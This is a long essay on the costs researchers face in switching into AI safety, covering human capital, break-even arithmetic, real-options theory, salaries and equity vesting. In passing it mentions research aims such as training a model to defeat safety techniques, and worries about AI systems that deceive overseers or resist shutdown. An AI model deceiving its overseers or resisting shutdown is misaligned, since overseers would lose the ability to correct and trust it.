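# Switching costs and opportunity costs in research careers, and whether early specialisation keeps talented people out of AI safety

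## What it would mean for specialisation to lock people out

Researchers build up skills, a reputation and professional contacts in one field, and much of this is worth less in another. They therefore lose something by changing field, and the loss may grow as their careers go on. If it does, people who specialise early could find newer fields closed to them in practice, however able they are. AI safety, the research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, is one of those newer fields, and hardly anyone worked in it when today's senior scientists chose their subjects.

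A hypothetical structural biologist, aged 33, finished her doctorate four years ago and now holds a postdoctoral post. She is good at working out the shapes of proteins by freezing them and imaging them with an electron microscope. Hiring committees in her field know the journals she publishes in, her former supervisor will recommend her to colleagues, and she expects to apply for assistant professorships within the year. Then she comes to think that AI safety matters more. If she moves, she will spend perhaps a year learning to build and test machine-learning models, and earn little while she does. She will have no use for her skill at preparing frozen samples. Few people who hire in AI safety will know her supervisor or be able to judge her papers. She will also give up the professorship she might have won, with its salary and security, and the protein research she would have done there.

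To separate these losses, suppose the move were frictionless, so that she could start in AI safety tomorrow with the same skill, standing and circle of colleagues that she has now in biology. She would still give up the professorship, the salary and the protein research. These make up her opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative she gives up. But she would not have to retrain for a year, find her sample preparation skills useless, or find that her supervisor's word no longer counts. Those losses are her switching cost, which is what a person loses or pays because of the move itself. The pay she misses while retraining could count as either, but it fits better with the switching cost because a frictionless move would spare her the loss. Counting it twice would make moving look worse than it is.

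The distinction matters most to anyone trying to persuade her to move into AI safety. A higher salary there would offset her opportunity cost, but she would still need just as much retraining. A paid year of training would reduce her switching cost without making the professorship any less attractive.

Opportunity cost can be large even when someone has little of a career to lose. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), a report from a picnic for people worried about AI, describes Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down a software engineering job at Amazon with a salary of nearly $200,000 to take a fellowship at Pivotal, an AI safety nonprofit, for a third of the pay. The difference was roughly $130,000 a year. But he had no standing at Amazon to lose, and a software engineer already has some of the skills that technical safety work needs. His case doesn't show how many others in his position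 took the salary, because he is one person and the reporter met him among people already worried about AI.

The nine years the biologist has put into her subject since starting her doctorate do not belong on her list. They are what economists call a sunk cost. She cannot recover them by staying or by leaving, so they give her no reason to do either. But the skill she gained in those years is a good reason to stay, because she would forfeit its future return by moving. If she can solve in four months a structure that would take a newcomer two years, she will still be able to do that next year, and somebody will still pay her for it.

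A researcher can tell a real cost of leaving from a sunk cost by asking whether her reason for staying would still hold if she had acquired her skills overnight and without effort. The prospect of running her own laboratory in two years would still be a reason to stay, but the nine years she has already spent would not. Professional identity is harder to classify. Someone who has called herself a biologist since she was twenty may dread having to stop, and if she really would be unhappier, her unhappiness is a switching cost. She makes a mistake only if her dread is just a feeling that leaving would waste the earlier years.

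A researcher may stay in a field because of sunk costs, to protect a valuable skill, or because she enjoys the work, and these cases look alike from outside. Lock-in means that she stays because the switching costs are too high, although she would choose another field if she were starting afresh.

### Skills that travel and skills that do not

Economists call a person's stock of productive skills human capital, and the usual way of dividing it into general and specific kinds goes back to Gary Becker. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) counts on-the-job training among the activities that mainly affect a person's future well-being, in this case through earnings. General training makes a worker more productive at many firms, while specific training does so mainly at the firm that provides it. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) restates the argument that employers in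 a competitive labour market will not invest in general training, since a rival can hire the worker away, but will invest in specific training because the worker cannot take it elsewhere.

Becker distinguished general skills from those specific to a firm. For researchers, it makes more sense to ask whether skills are specific to a field, because a structural biologist can take her microscopy skills to another university and lose very little. Her statistics, programming and habit of designing controlled experiments are general human capital. Her skill at handling frozen samples is almost entirely specific to her field. Her experience of reconstructing three-dimensional shapes from noisy images falls in between, since it has probably taught her some of what machine learning requires. Transferability is the share of her productivity that she keeps when she changes fields, and it depends on the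 new field as much as on her. She might keep most of her productivity in drug design and half of it in AI safety.

Most of what the biologist would have to learn is useful across the AI industry, so a safety organisation that paid for her year of training could soon lose her to an ordinary AI company. By Becker's reasoning, the organisation therefore has reason to prefer people who are already trained, which leaves her or a charitable funder to pay. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* weakens this conclusion somewhat, because in its model an employer that can also offer specific training gains a reason to pay for general training. It is doubtful that this helps much in an organisation of five people.

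None of this explains why researchers should be more specialised now than they used to be. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argued that if knowledge accumulates as technology advances, each generation of innovators may have more to learn than the last. When the amount to learn in a subject doubles, a student can study for twice as long, learn only half of the subject, or compromise between the two. Jones argued that innovators who study for longer and specialise more narrowly can each do less alone, so they rely more on teams, and economic growth may suffer. In the working-paper version, Jones (2005) argued that the same model could explain why doctorates were getting longer and academics were collaborating more.

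Both responses should make it harder to leave a field. After longer training, the biologist is older when she chooses whether to move, and has fewer working years to make up for what she loses by moving. Her training is also narrower, so more of what she knows is useful only in her own field. This is an inference from a theory about innovators in general, and neither Becker nor Jones studied AI safety.

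Parts of Jones's argument also support the opposite view. Teams allow a narrow specialist to contribute without mastering the rest of a subject, so a group that tests whether AI models could help someone make a pathogen might want the biologist with roughly the skills she already has. The burden of knowledge should also be lighter in a young field, where there is less to learn. But this is easy to overstate, because anyone who does technical safety work first has to learn a good deal of machine learning, which is no longer a small subject.

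### The field she would be entering

Technical researchers in AI safety try to make AI systems do what people intend (alignment), test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour (evaluation), and work out what happens inside them (interpretability). Others work on the laws, standards and company policies that constrain AI development (governance). According to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…'AI 안전' 인력 찾는 기업들*, OpenAI has advertised for alignment researchers to design experiments that assess whether a model follows human intentions and values. A sample project in Anthropic's job advert is to train a model to defeat safety techniques, then measure how well existing defences work against it.

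People in AI safety disagree about the field's boundaries. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash. Some researchers focus narrowly on whether models do what they are supposed to, while others worry about systems that deceive their overseers or resist being shut down. Critics see that worry as a distraction from harm AI is already doing. Any count of the people in the field therefore depends on which of these groups it includes.

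Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) is the newest count of the whole field. It estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, compared with 400 in his estimate for 2022. About 600 do technical work at 67 active organisations, and 500 do non-technical work at 49. The largest on his technical list are the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people; Anthropic, with 40; METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, with 31; Google DeepMind and the nonprofit Apart Research, with 30 each; and Goodfire, an interpretability company, with 29. These six account for about a third of the technical total, while more than half of the technical organisations have five people or fewer. University groups mostly have between 3 and 15. The largest non-technical employers are the European AI Office, with 50, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with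 40.

To get these figures, McAleese listed the organisations he could find, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and made what he calls an intuitive guess for each. For the technical figures, he tried to include only teams that work on safety full-time. The result is probably too low. One reader objected that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese had consistently revised his figures for past years upwards, and estimated that, if the pattern held, the true technical number could be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

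A later estimate for the large companies is much higher. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety, about 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese has 25 at OpenAI, 15 in technical work and 10 in governance. Hiring over six months is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap, and Mentat complains that the column doesn't define its category, so Olson and McAleese were probably counting different jobs. Replacing McAleese's figure for the same companies with Olson's would raise the total for the field to a little under 1,400.

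Many more people publish on safety than either count includes. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of papers accepted at AI conferences, found 34 on safety in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The 2025 figure is about two papers for every technical researcher on McAleese's list, and conference papers usually have several authors. Even if the survey defines safety more loosely than the list does, many of these authors presumably work in university departments and company teams where safety is one interest among several. A computer scientist can join them without changing employer, which would be harder for the biologist. The question of lock-out is whether people like her can become entrants, meaning people who begin to work mainly on AI safety, whether from study or from another career.

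### Four claims in one

The statement that early specialisation keeps talented people out of AI safety combines four claims, and each could be true while the next is false.

The first condition is that skills are specific, meaning that much of what researchers learn in other fields loses its value when they move to AI safety. Studies of science in general measure the "pivot penalty", which is how far the success of a researcher's work falls after a change of subject. They cannot settle the question for AI safety, where employers may care mostly about programming and experimental judgement that a biologist already has.

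The cost of moving must also rise with time in a field. Finding that people move less as they get older would be only weak evidence for this, because many of those who have stayed in a field for twenty years are well suited to it. People learn how well a field fits their talents and tastes, which economists call match quality, partly by trying it. Some costs may even fall with seniority. A professor with a permanent post can change her research topic and keep her salary, but a postdoc on a two-year contract can't count on that.

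The cost must also be high enough to stop people who would otherwise move. Even a real and rising cost can stop nobody if those who want to move expect to gain more than they lose. The claim also requires that some people would move if the cost were lower. A chemist who has never heard of AI safety, or who has looked into it and found the arguments poor, faces no barrier that retraining money could remove. The best test would be to pay for some researchers' moves and compare their careers with those of similar researchers who got no help, to estimate what would have happened without the money.

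Finally, the people kept out by the cost would have to add something that the actual entrants do not. If the biologist stays away and an organisation fills the post with somebody else, AI safety loses only the difference between her work and that person's. The other person might do the job just as well or better, because a talent for protein structures doesn't guarantee a talent for AI safety. But the loss could also be large. In a field of one or two thousand people, a few dozen experienced scientists who knew things that nobody else there knew would be a noticeable addition, much more so than a few dozen more people with the same training as the present staff.

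## How the decision to switch works

A researcher who changes field pays a cost at once and collects the gain, if there is one, over years. She should move if

Σ (Nₜ − Hₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ > F, summing from t = 1 to t = T.

Nₜ is the value of her work in the new field in year t after the move. Hₜ is the value of the work she would have done that year in her present ("home") field. T is the number of years that count, usually the years left in her career. The discount rate r makes later years count for less. At 5 per cent, a unit of work done a year from now is worth about 0.95 today. F is the one-off cost of moving. "Value" can mean pay, enjoyment, good done for other people or some mixture of these, as long as she uses the same measure throughout.

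The value of her work in the new field depends on how much of her skill transfers and how quickly she learns the rest. N is what she would produce there in a year at full skill. Transferability is the share of N she can produce in her first year, and L is the number of years she then needs to reach N. If transferability is 40 per cent and L is three, she produces 40 per cent of N in the first year, 60 in the second, 80 in the third and 100 from the fourth. L may be getting shorter as AI tools make learning easier.

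Her opportunity cost enters the rule as Hₜ. The time she spends retraining is a switching cost that lowers Nₜ, and her other switching costs, such as course fees, the job search and the standing she leaves behind, make up F. The search alone can take a long time. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) is an account by someone who had last applied for a job in 1994 and wanted to work on reducing risks to humanity's survival. By the end of 2024 the author had spent about 740 hours, or more than 18 full-time weeks, on courses, conferences, meetings with some 140 people and 21 job applications, and was still looking in 2025. Some of those hours were spent learning rather than searching.

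### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured from scientists in general or people in AI safety. Suppose the structural biologist produces 1.0 units of output a year in her current field and would produce 1.5 in AI safety at full skill. Her transferability is 40 per cent, L is three years and F is 1, a full year of her present output.

In her first year she produces 0.6, 0.4 less than she would have in biology. She is 0.1 behind in the second year, 0.2 ahead in the third and 0.5 ahead in every year after that. Without discounting, her gains cover F and the early shortfall in the sixth year. If she had already used a lot of machine learning and her transferability were 70 per cent, she would produce 1.05 in her first year, slightly more than in biology, and would break even in the fourth.

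A new biology graduate produces only 0.6 a year in her own field. Her transferability is lower, at 30 per cent, but she has little standing to lose, so her F is 0.3. If she could also reach 1.5 after three years of learning, she would break even in the third year.

| End of year | Established, 40% transferable | Established, 70% transferable | New graduate, 30% transferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.40 | −0.95 | −0.45 |
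| 2 | −1.50 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −1.30 | −0.40 | +0.30 |
| 4 | −0.80 | +0.10 | +1.20 |
| 5 | −0.30 | +0.60 | +2.10 |
| 6 | +0.20 | +1.10 | +3.00 |

*Running total of gains and losses from moving, after subtracting F, without discounting.*

The graduate's result makes switching look slightly better than it is, because it assumes her output in biology would stay at 0.6. If it would have risen to 1.0 over the same three years, she breaks even in the fourth year instead.

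The established biologist takes longer to break even than the graduate mostly because of opportunity cost. At full skill, the graduate gains 0.9 a year by having moved, and the biologist only 0.5. Their switching costs are fairly similar. The biologist's shortfall while learning adds up to 1.8, and adding F makes 2.8. The graduate's shortfall adds up to 2.1, because she starts from further back, and adding F makes 2.4. If the biologist had the graduate's switching cost, she would still need 4.8 years to break even instead of 5.6. If she kept her own switching cost but had the graduate's poor alternative, she would need 3.1. A senior researcher who stays put may therefore be staying because her current job is good rather than because her switching cost is high.

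Over a whole career, costs of this size shouldn't stop her either. At 33 she has perhaps thirty working years left, and a gain of 0.5 a year over thirty years adds up to 15, compared with a switching cost of 2.8. Discounting at 5 per cent only moves her break-even point from the sixth year to the seventh. Switching costs can hold back someone with decades to recover them only if the yearly gain is small, she can't afford the first years, or the costs are much larger than one to three years of output.

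### When only the next few years count

Many people who worry about AI doubt that they have thirty years in which their work will matter. If only three years count, the biologist loses 1.3 by moving, and loses 0.4 even with a transferability of 70 per cent. The graduate still gains 0.3, or loses 0.1 if she would have progressed in her original field. When the deadline is fixed, waiting also makes moving less worthwhile. The biologist gains 0.2 if she moves with six years left, but loses 0.3 if she waits another year.

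Switching can still make sense over a short horizon, because whatever makes the horizon short may also make the work more valuable. Over three years, the biologist would break even if a fully skilled year in AI safety were worth 2.2 years of her biology, rather than 1.5. With the higher transferability, 1.7 would be enough. Someone who thinks the next three years will decide whether AI goes well could easily believe the ratio is that high.

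Few people are certain of a three-year horizon, though, and uncertainty changes the calculation a good deal. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay on how to plan for transformative AI. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is already doubling the pace of science. His median date for it is 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it will arrive within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 per cent of the expected value it would otherwise have. He includes a doctorate and a major career change among the projects that are slow to produce results.

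One chance in five over five years is a little over 4 per cent a year. If that yearly chance stayed the same, and work done after transformative AI had no value, the biologist's expected gains would cover F in the seventh year instead of the sixth. A reader's reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives much higher probabilities, though for the full automation of AI research, with 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. That is about 13 per cent a year, and her expected gains would then cover F in the tenth year. The move is still worthwhile if she would have a long career without the early arrival of AI, because her large gain in that case makes up for the large loss she would take if AI did arrive early.

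### Move now, or build skills first

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity and wrote its new book of advice, described two opposing views on timing. One is that people should act as if AI will advance quickly, because the world will be least prepared in that case and their work will make the most difference. If they are wrong, they can find something else to do later. The other is that most people can help more if they first have time to become good at something. Todd guessed that someone who had spent ten years rising through government might be able to help ten or even a hundred times as much as a new graduate.

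The reader who replied to Ord is firmly for moving now, because few people are working on the problem and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. The reader adds that work aimed at the next few years usually remains useful if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at the longer term tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

Even on that reader's own odds, building skills first can be the better choice, but this depends heavily on how many of the people who set out to become influential succeed. At 13 per cent a year, there is about a one in four chance that ten years remain. If Todd's tenfold figure is right, the expected contribution for each year of work is therefore 2.5 times a graduate's. But Todd was comparing a graduate with somebody for whom the ten years had gone well. If only one in five people reaches such a position, and the other four contribute no more than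 they would have as graduates, the average contribution is 2.8 times a graduate's. Multiplied by the one in four chance, its expected value falls to 0.7 times a graduate's.

Todd suggests planning for a date slightly later than the short scenario. A person's ability to help rises over time while the value of each bit of help falls, and he puts the best year for impact where the two curves cross. More exactly, a person should keep building their ability until it grows by a smaller percentage each year than the value of each bit of help falls. Tenfold growth over ten years is about 26 per cent a year, well above a 13 per cent annual decline in that value. A senior scientist who improves by 5 per cent a year would already lose impact by waiting. This agrees with Todd's advice that younger people should give more weight to the medium term, while established people can concentrate on the short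 scenarios.

The best reply from those who favour switching now is that people build skills in AI safety too. Todd said that those who took up his organisation's call to work on AI around 2016 are now often senior in nonprofits, safety teams and governments, and that he almost wishes he had followed the advice himself. He also thinks people can switch quickly. Some have made dramatic changes within months by taking a short course, talking to as many people in the field as they could and doing a small project to show employers. But he said many of the jobs are very competitive, and he advises people who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, such as at a startup or in government.

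Ord argues that slow projects can have a large enough payoff to make up for the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for when AI might arrive. He worries that people in the field may have moved from guarding against AI arriving early to planning as if it will. His argument is partly about the whole field, where some people can prepare for AI arriving in 2028 and others for 2040, so it is less helpful to one biologist deciding whether to switch.

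Neither side says enough about which skills to build. If the graduate spends her ten years becoming an expert on protein structure, her opportunity cost will rise along with her ability, and she will end up in the position of the established biologist, who needs six years to break even instead of three. Ten years of programming, statistics or government work would leave her able to help more without making the move much harder. "Build skills first" is good advice for somebody who builds general skills, but narrow ones can lead to lock-in.

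### The value of waiting

So far the biologist has decided once, using numbers she knows. In practice she can wait until she knows more, and she can't get F back if the move goes badly. Economists have studied the same problem in firms that build factories. Their theory is about investment and doesn't cover scientists or AI safety.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) begins with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected income is worth $1,100, so building today brings an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is $386 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, but if it had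 to build today or never, it should build today.

Pindyck then works through a more general model, first examined by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, in which the value of a project drifts and fluctuates all the time. The rule that comes out of it is usually associated with Pindyck and his fellow economist Avinash Dixit. The firm should wait until the value of the project, V, reaches

V* = b/(b − 1) × I,

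where I is the sunk cost of investing, and

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the interest rate. The payout rate, δ, is the income the firm misses each year by waiting, as a share of the project's value. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in that value.

The threshold follows from two conditions. The right to invest later is worth aVᵇ, where a is a constant. At the threshold, this must equal what the firm gets by investing, V − I, since otherwise the firm would have a reason to act earlier or later. Both values must also change at the same rate there as V rises, so abVᵇ⁻¹ = 1. Together, these conditions give V − I = V/b, and the rule follows. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, 1997) describes the choice as a trade-off in which waiting makes the net benefit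 larger but delays it.

In Pindyck's standard case, the interest rate r and the payout rate δ are both 4 per cent, and volatility is 20 per cent. The terms in r − δ are then zero, so b is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, and the threshold is twice the cost of the investment. At that threshold, the right to wait, which the firm gives up by investing, is worth as much as the investment costs.

For the biologist, this roughly means that her gains should add up to 2, rather than 1, to justify the move. Without discounting, she would need eight years of work ahead of her instead of six. She also can't recover what she loses while learning. If she counts that as sunk too, her whole switching cost doubles from 2.8 to 5.6, and she needs a little over eleven years.

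The threshold depends heavily on the inputs, and there is no obvious way to measure the volatility of a career. Raising σ to 30 per cent lifts the threshold from 2 times the cost to about 2.8. Raising δ to 8 per cent lowers it to about 1.4, and raising δ to 20 per cent lowers it to 1.12. For a researcher who thinks AI may advance quickly, δ is high because each year of waiting uses up a large share of the years that count. She therefore has little reason to wait, but she also gains less by moving, so she should probably move soon or not at all.

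A person can also move at the wrong time without losing much. In the standard case, someone who moves when the value is 1.5 times the cost gains 0.5 times the cost, while the best possible plan from that point has an expected gain of 0.56 times the cost. The rule therefore gives the biologist a reason not to rush into a move whose value barely exceeds its cost, but only a weak reason to delay one whose value is well above it.

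Waiting is also worthwhile only if she learns something that helps her decide. During a year in biology, she might learn whether funding for AI safety is holding up. She is less likely to learn when transformative AI will arrive. Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that this uncertainty will probably last until the events happen, when it will be too late for most responses. She also won't learn from a year in biology whether she is good at AI safety research.

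Pindyck calls the lost chance to wait an opportunity cost of investing. For a researcher, it fits better with switching costs, because she would lose nothing by switching early if she could return to her old field at no cost. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) counts it as a sunk cost.

### Why people stay after the reasons have changed

If leaving a field and returning to it are both costly, people will stay wherever they already are under a range of conditions. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause. In Pindyck's example, companies opened many copper mines in the 1970s, when prices were high, and kept them running in the mid-1980s, when prices had fallen to their lowest in real terms since the Great Depression. They did so because closing a mine and reopening it later would have been expensive, and the price might have recovered. In Dixit's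 model of the same behaviour, uncertainty raises the price at which a firm will enter an industry and lowers the price at which it will leave.

Two equally talented scientists could therefore work in different fields for twenty years, each with good reason to stay, only because one of them chose a subject before AI safety existed. That scientist may be locked in without having made any mistake about sunk costs. Because waiting can be worthwhile, the biologist's decision to stay also doesn't mean that the switching costs exceed the benefits of moving. The benefits might be one and a half times the costs, and she could still have good reason to wait.

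Pindyck argues that stable and credible government policy may do more for investment than tax incentives. By the same reasoning, a funder who could promise five years of salary might persuade more researchers to leave secure jobs than one who offered a large bonus and a one-year contract. The theory also implies that a temporary increase in funding could have lasting effects, because people who had moved would have a reason to stay after it ended.

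### Trying before moving

A trial changes the calculation because a researcher can find out whether a move is a good idea without committing all of her switching cost. Pindyck describes a model by Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman in which each stage of an investment reveals something about its value. In his own version, a widget factory costs $1,200, more than its expected income of $1,100, and the firm must build it this year or never. But for $50 the firm can first find out whether the price of widgets will go up. If it will, the factory is worth $1,600 and the firm builds it; otherwise the firm doesn't build. The $50 is worth spending because it gives the firm an even chance of making $400.

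Suppose the biologist thinks she is equally likely to produce 2.0 a year or only 1.0 in AI safety at full skill. If she has five years, moving without a trial would gain her 1.6 in the good case and lose her 2.2 in the bad one, an average loss of 0.3. Now suppose she can first take three months' leave to do a safety project, giving up 0.25 of output, and learn from it which case she is in. If she then moves only in the good case, with five years still ahead of her, her expected gain is 0.8 minus 0.25, or 0.55. She would learn less from a real trial, because three months is a short time to judge research ability.

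The leave also helps in another way if she has the right to return. The option rule multiplies only the costs she can't recover, and those are small if she can go back to her laboratory after three months. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* notes that economists have suggested the ordinary rule, without any extra margin, gives the right timing when an investment is fully reversible. Fellowships of a few months can serve as such trials, but only for people whose jobs are still there afterwards. A postdoc who misses a hiring season may not be able to return.

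### Who gains and who pays

The same rule can give different answers depending on whether it counts the good a researcher does or the value of the work to her. The biologist might do 1.5 units of good a year in AI safety against 1.0 in biology, and still prefer biology because the pay and security are better. If a year in AI safety is worth only 0.9 to her, against 1.0 in biology, she never breaks even personally, however long her career is. *Longtermists should work on AI*, an essay addressed to people who give great weight to the far future, argues that most of them would do the most good by working on AI. It also acknowledges that most people value other things too, and that a big career change can be extremely costly to them.

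She may also overestimate the good she would do. If the safety organisation could otherwise have hired someone who would produce 1.2 a year, it gains 0.3 by hiring her. If another biologist takes her old post and produces 0.9, biology loses 0.1. The net gain is then 0.2 a year, rather than the 0.5 in the worked example.

Some of her losses from switching are also smaller for the world than for her. When she gives up her standing in biology, the grants and posts she would have won go to other people, who may do nearly as much with them. The year she spends retraining is a loss to both her and the world. A funder who wants to do good should therefore be more willing to pay for her move than she is to pay for it herself, but a single payment of F may not be enough. If she values each year in AI safety at 0.1 less than a year in biology, she will also need something to make up that difference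 each year she stays.

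## Pay, position and security: what a researcher gives up

How much lost pay a funder would have to cover when a researcher moves into AI safety depends first on what she earns now. The move can multiply one person's salary and cut another's by more than half. Job adverts from 2025 and 2026 give the best public figures. They show pre-tax pay for new recruits, which may differ from what existing staff earn. Companies also give equity (shares or rights to shares), but their adverts don't give its value.

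### What employers offer

A research institute, a government institute and a company have all advertised research jobs in London, so their salaries can be compared. For a two-year research post that closed to applicants in June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465, which is close to what a university might pay a postdoc. AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, offered £85,000 to £95,000 in April 2026 for a research scientist at Level 4 of its scale. Its April 2025 advert for a *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist* listed £145,000 at Level 7. Anthropic offered alignment researchers £250,000 to £270,000 plus equity in January 2026.

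The government figures include an unusual supplement, a "technical talent allowance" that AISI pays technical staff on top of their base salary. At Level 4 the allowance more than doubles the base salary of £42,495. Without it, a postdoc would lose money by joining, since that base salary is below the bottom of the Turing range.

In the United States, one nonprofit now offers base pay similar to a leading company's. METR (2026) advertised a technical research post in March at $285,548 to $503,116, and said it might pay exceptional researchers much more. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised a base range of $315,000 to $340,000 for its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* post, and has since raised the range to $350,000 to $500,000.

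| Post | Date | Yearly pay without equity | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment, San Francisco | January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 | Yes |
| METR, technical staff, Berkeley | March 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | None listed |
| Anthropic, alignment, London | January 2026 | £250,000–£270,000 | Yes |
| *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, Level 7 | April 2025 | £145,000 | None |
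| AISI, Level 4 | April 2026 | £85,000–£95,000 | None |
| The Alan Turing Institute, two-year post | June 2026 | £45,505–£51,465 | None |

These figures go out of date quickly. In April 2025, METR advertised a pay range of $158,000 to $276,000, and both ends of its March 2026 range are about 80 per cent higher. The two adverts may be for different jobs, so the difference doesn't reliably measure a pay rise. But anyone who decided against METR because of the older figures has reason to reconsider.

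### A rise for some and a cut for others

For a postdoc on the Turing salary, pay is a reason to move. A Level 4 job at AISI would pay her between 1.7 and 2.1 times as much, and one on Anthropic's London team about five or six times as much. If she first spent a year retraining without an income, she would lose about £50,000. If AISI then paid her £35,000 a year more than the Turing did, she would make that up in about a year and a half.

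She would have to get the job first, though. Anthropic looks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and conducts all its interviews for the role in the programming language Python. It also warned applicants to the London team that they might hear nothing unless they were an unusually strong fit. She would therefore have to pay for her retraining before knowing whether she would get the higher salary, and her opportunity cost is low only if she has a fair chance of getting it.

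An engineer already at an AI company has no retraining to do, so her switching cost may be small, but she would take a pay cut every year she stayed in the new job. If she left a £250,000 post at Anthropic in London for the top of the AISI scale, she would lose £105,000 a year before counting any equity. At Level 4 she would lose at least £155,000 a year.

A nonprofit might also cut her pay, depending on which one she joined. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with top AI labs, and METR matches pension contributions of up to 8 per cent of salary, so her loss there might be almost entirely equity. Matthew Khoriaty joined a fellowship at Pivotal for about a third of what Amazon had offered him. McAleese's count suggests that most technical safety organisations are very small, and few of them could probably match METR's pay.

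### Does a weak job market make it cheaper to start?

Khoriaty had an offer to turn down, but a graduate without one gives up only the chance of finding a job, so weak entry-level hiring in 2026 would lower her opportunity cost. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose she would normally have an 80 per cent chance of landing a $200,000 job, and a weak market halves that to 40 per cent. Her expected pay for the year would fall from $160,000 to $80,000, and the expected cost of taking a $67,000 fellowship instead would fall from $93,000 to $13,000.

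When employers cut back, the opportunity cost of moving into AI safety falls least for the most sought-after graduates, because they still get other offers. If these are also the people AI safety organisations most want, a weak market will bring in more applicants without making the best ones much easier to recruit. Competition is already severe. Successif, which advises professionals on moving into AI risk work, reports hundreds of applicants for a single post, and sometimes more than a thousand.

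A weak market also makes it riskier to try AI safety for a year. If the fellowship doesn't lead to a job, the graduate has to look for ordinary work in the same poor conditions, perhaps alongside newer graduates. She can't count on one of the large salaries either. In March 2026, METR advertised for an infrastructure engineer at $285,548 to $428,581, but required at least eight years of professional experience. Having little to give up therefore helps most when a graduate can find a funded place now and would be happy to use the skills elsewhere.

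### Rewards that depend on staying

A yearly salary leaves out rewards that an employer promises now and delivers later, such as equity. Equity usually "vests", or becomes the employee's to keep, in instalments. If she leaves, she loses whatever has not vested.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI companies were racing towards systems they couldn't control. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been there for four months and that employees must stay for six before any equity vests. By leaving two months early, he gave up all his Anthropic equity. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made the loss easier to bear.

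His case shows that unvested equity doesn't keep everybody from leaving, but it is little evidence of how many people do stay for it. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, Coxon had spent his three years at the two companies on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. He was resigning over safety, not moving into safety research. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. If she is right about the shares, those researchers may have waited for them to vest, or may have become worried later.

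Vesting probably affects when people leave more than whether they leave. Suppose an employee will receive shares worth $120,000 in two months. Until then, staying is worth an extra $60,000 a month to her. Once the shares vest, she keeps them wherever she works, and they may help her live on a lower salary. But if more shares vest every month after that, she always has another instalment to wait for. Anthropic also offers to match some donations of equity, so an employee who planned to donate her shares could also lose the matching money if she left.

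Unvested equity belongs with opportunity cost, because even somebody who could move without friction would give up payment for months she didn't work.

Academic rewards also depend on timing. An assistant professor at an American university typically has about six years to win tenure, a permanent post. If she leaves in the fifth year, she gives up a good chance of lifelong job security shortly before the decision. If she waits until she has tenure, her university may let her take a year's leave and come back, which can make it much easier to try other work.

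Grants and students can make it harder for her to leave after that. A funder normally pays a university for a particular project, so she can't spend a grant for protein research on testing AI models. Her doctoral students would need another supervisor, and some of them might have to change their projects. The structural biologist is a postdoc and has none of these obligations. If she had a two-year contract like the one at the Turing Institute, she would give up less by leaving in its last month than in its first.

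### Contracts and visas

Notice periods mostly cause delay. An employee who must give three months' notice can still accept a permanent job, though she may miss a fellowship with a fixed start date.

A non-compete clause forbids an employee from joining a competitor for some time after she leaves. California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, makes nearly all such clauses void. English courts will enforce one if it goes no further than necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Even then, it would be hard to describe a government institute as a competitor of an AI company, and harder still to describe an AI company as a competitor of a biology department. The clause matters most to an engineer in London who wants to leave one AI company for the safety team at another. If she has to spend a year out of the field, her knowledge of the newest models will be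 out of date when she returns.

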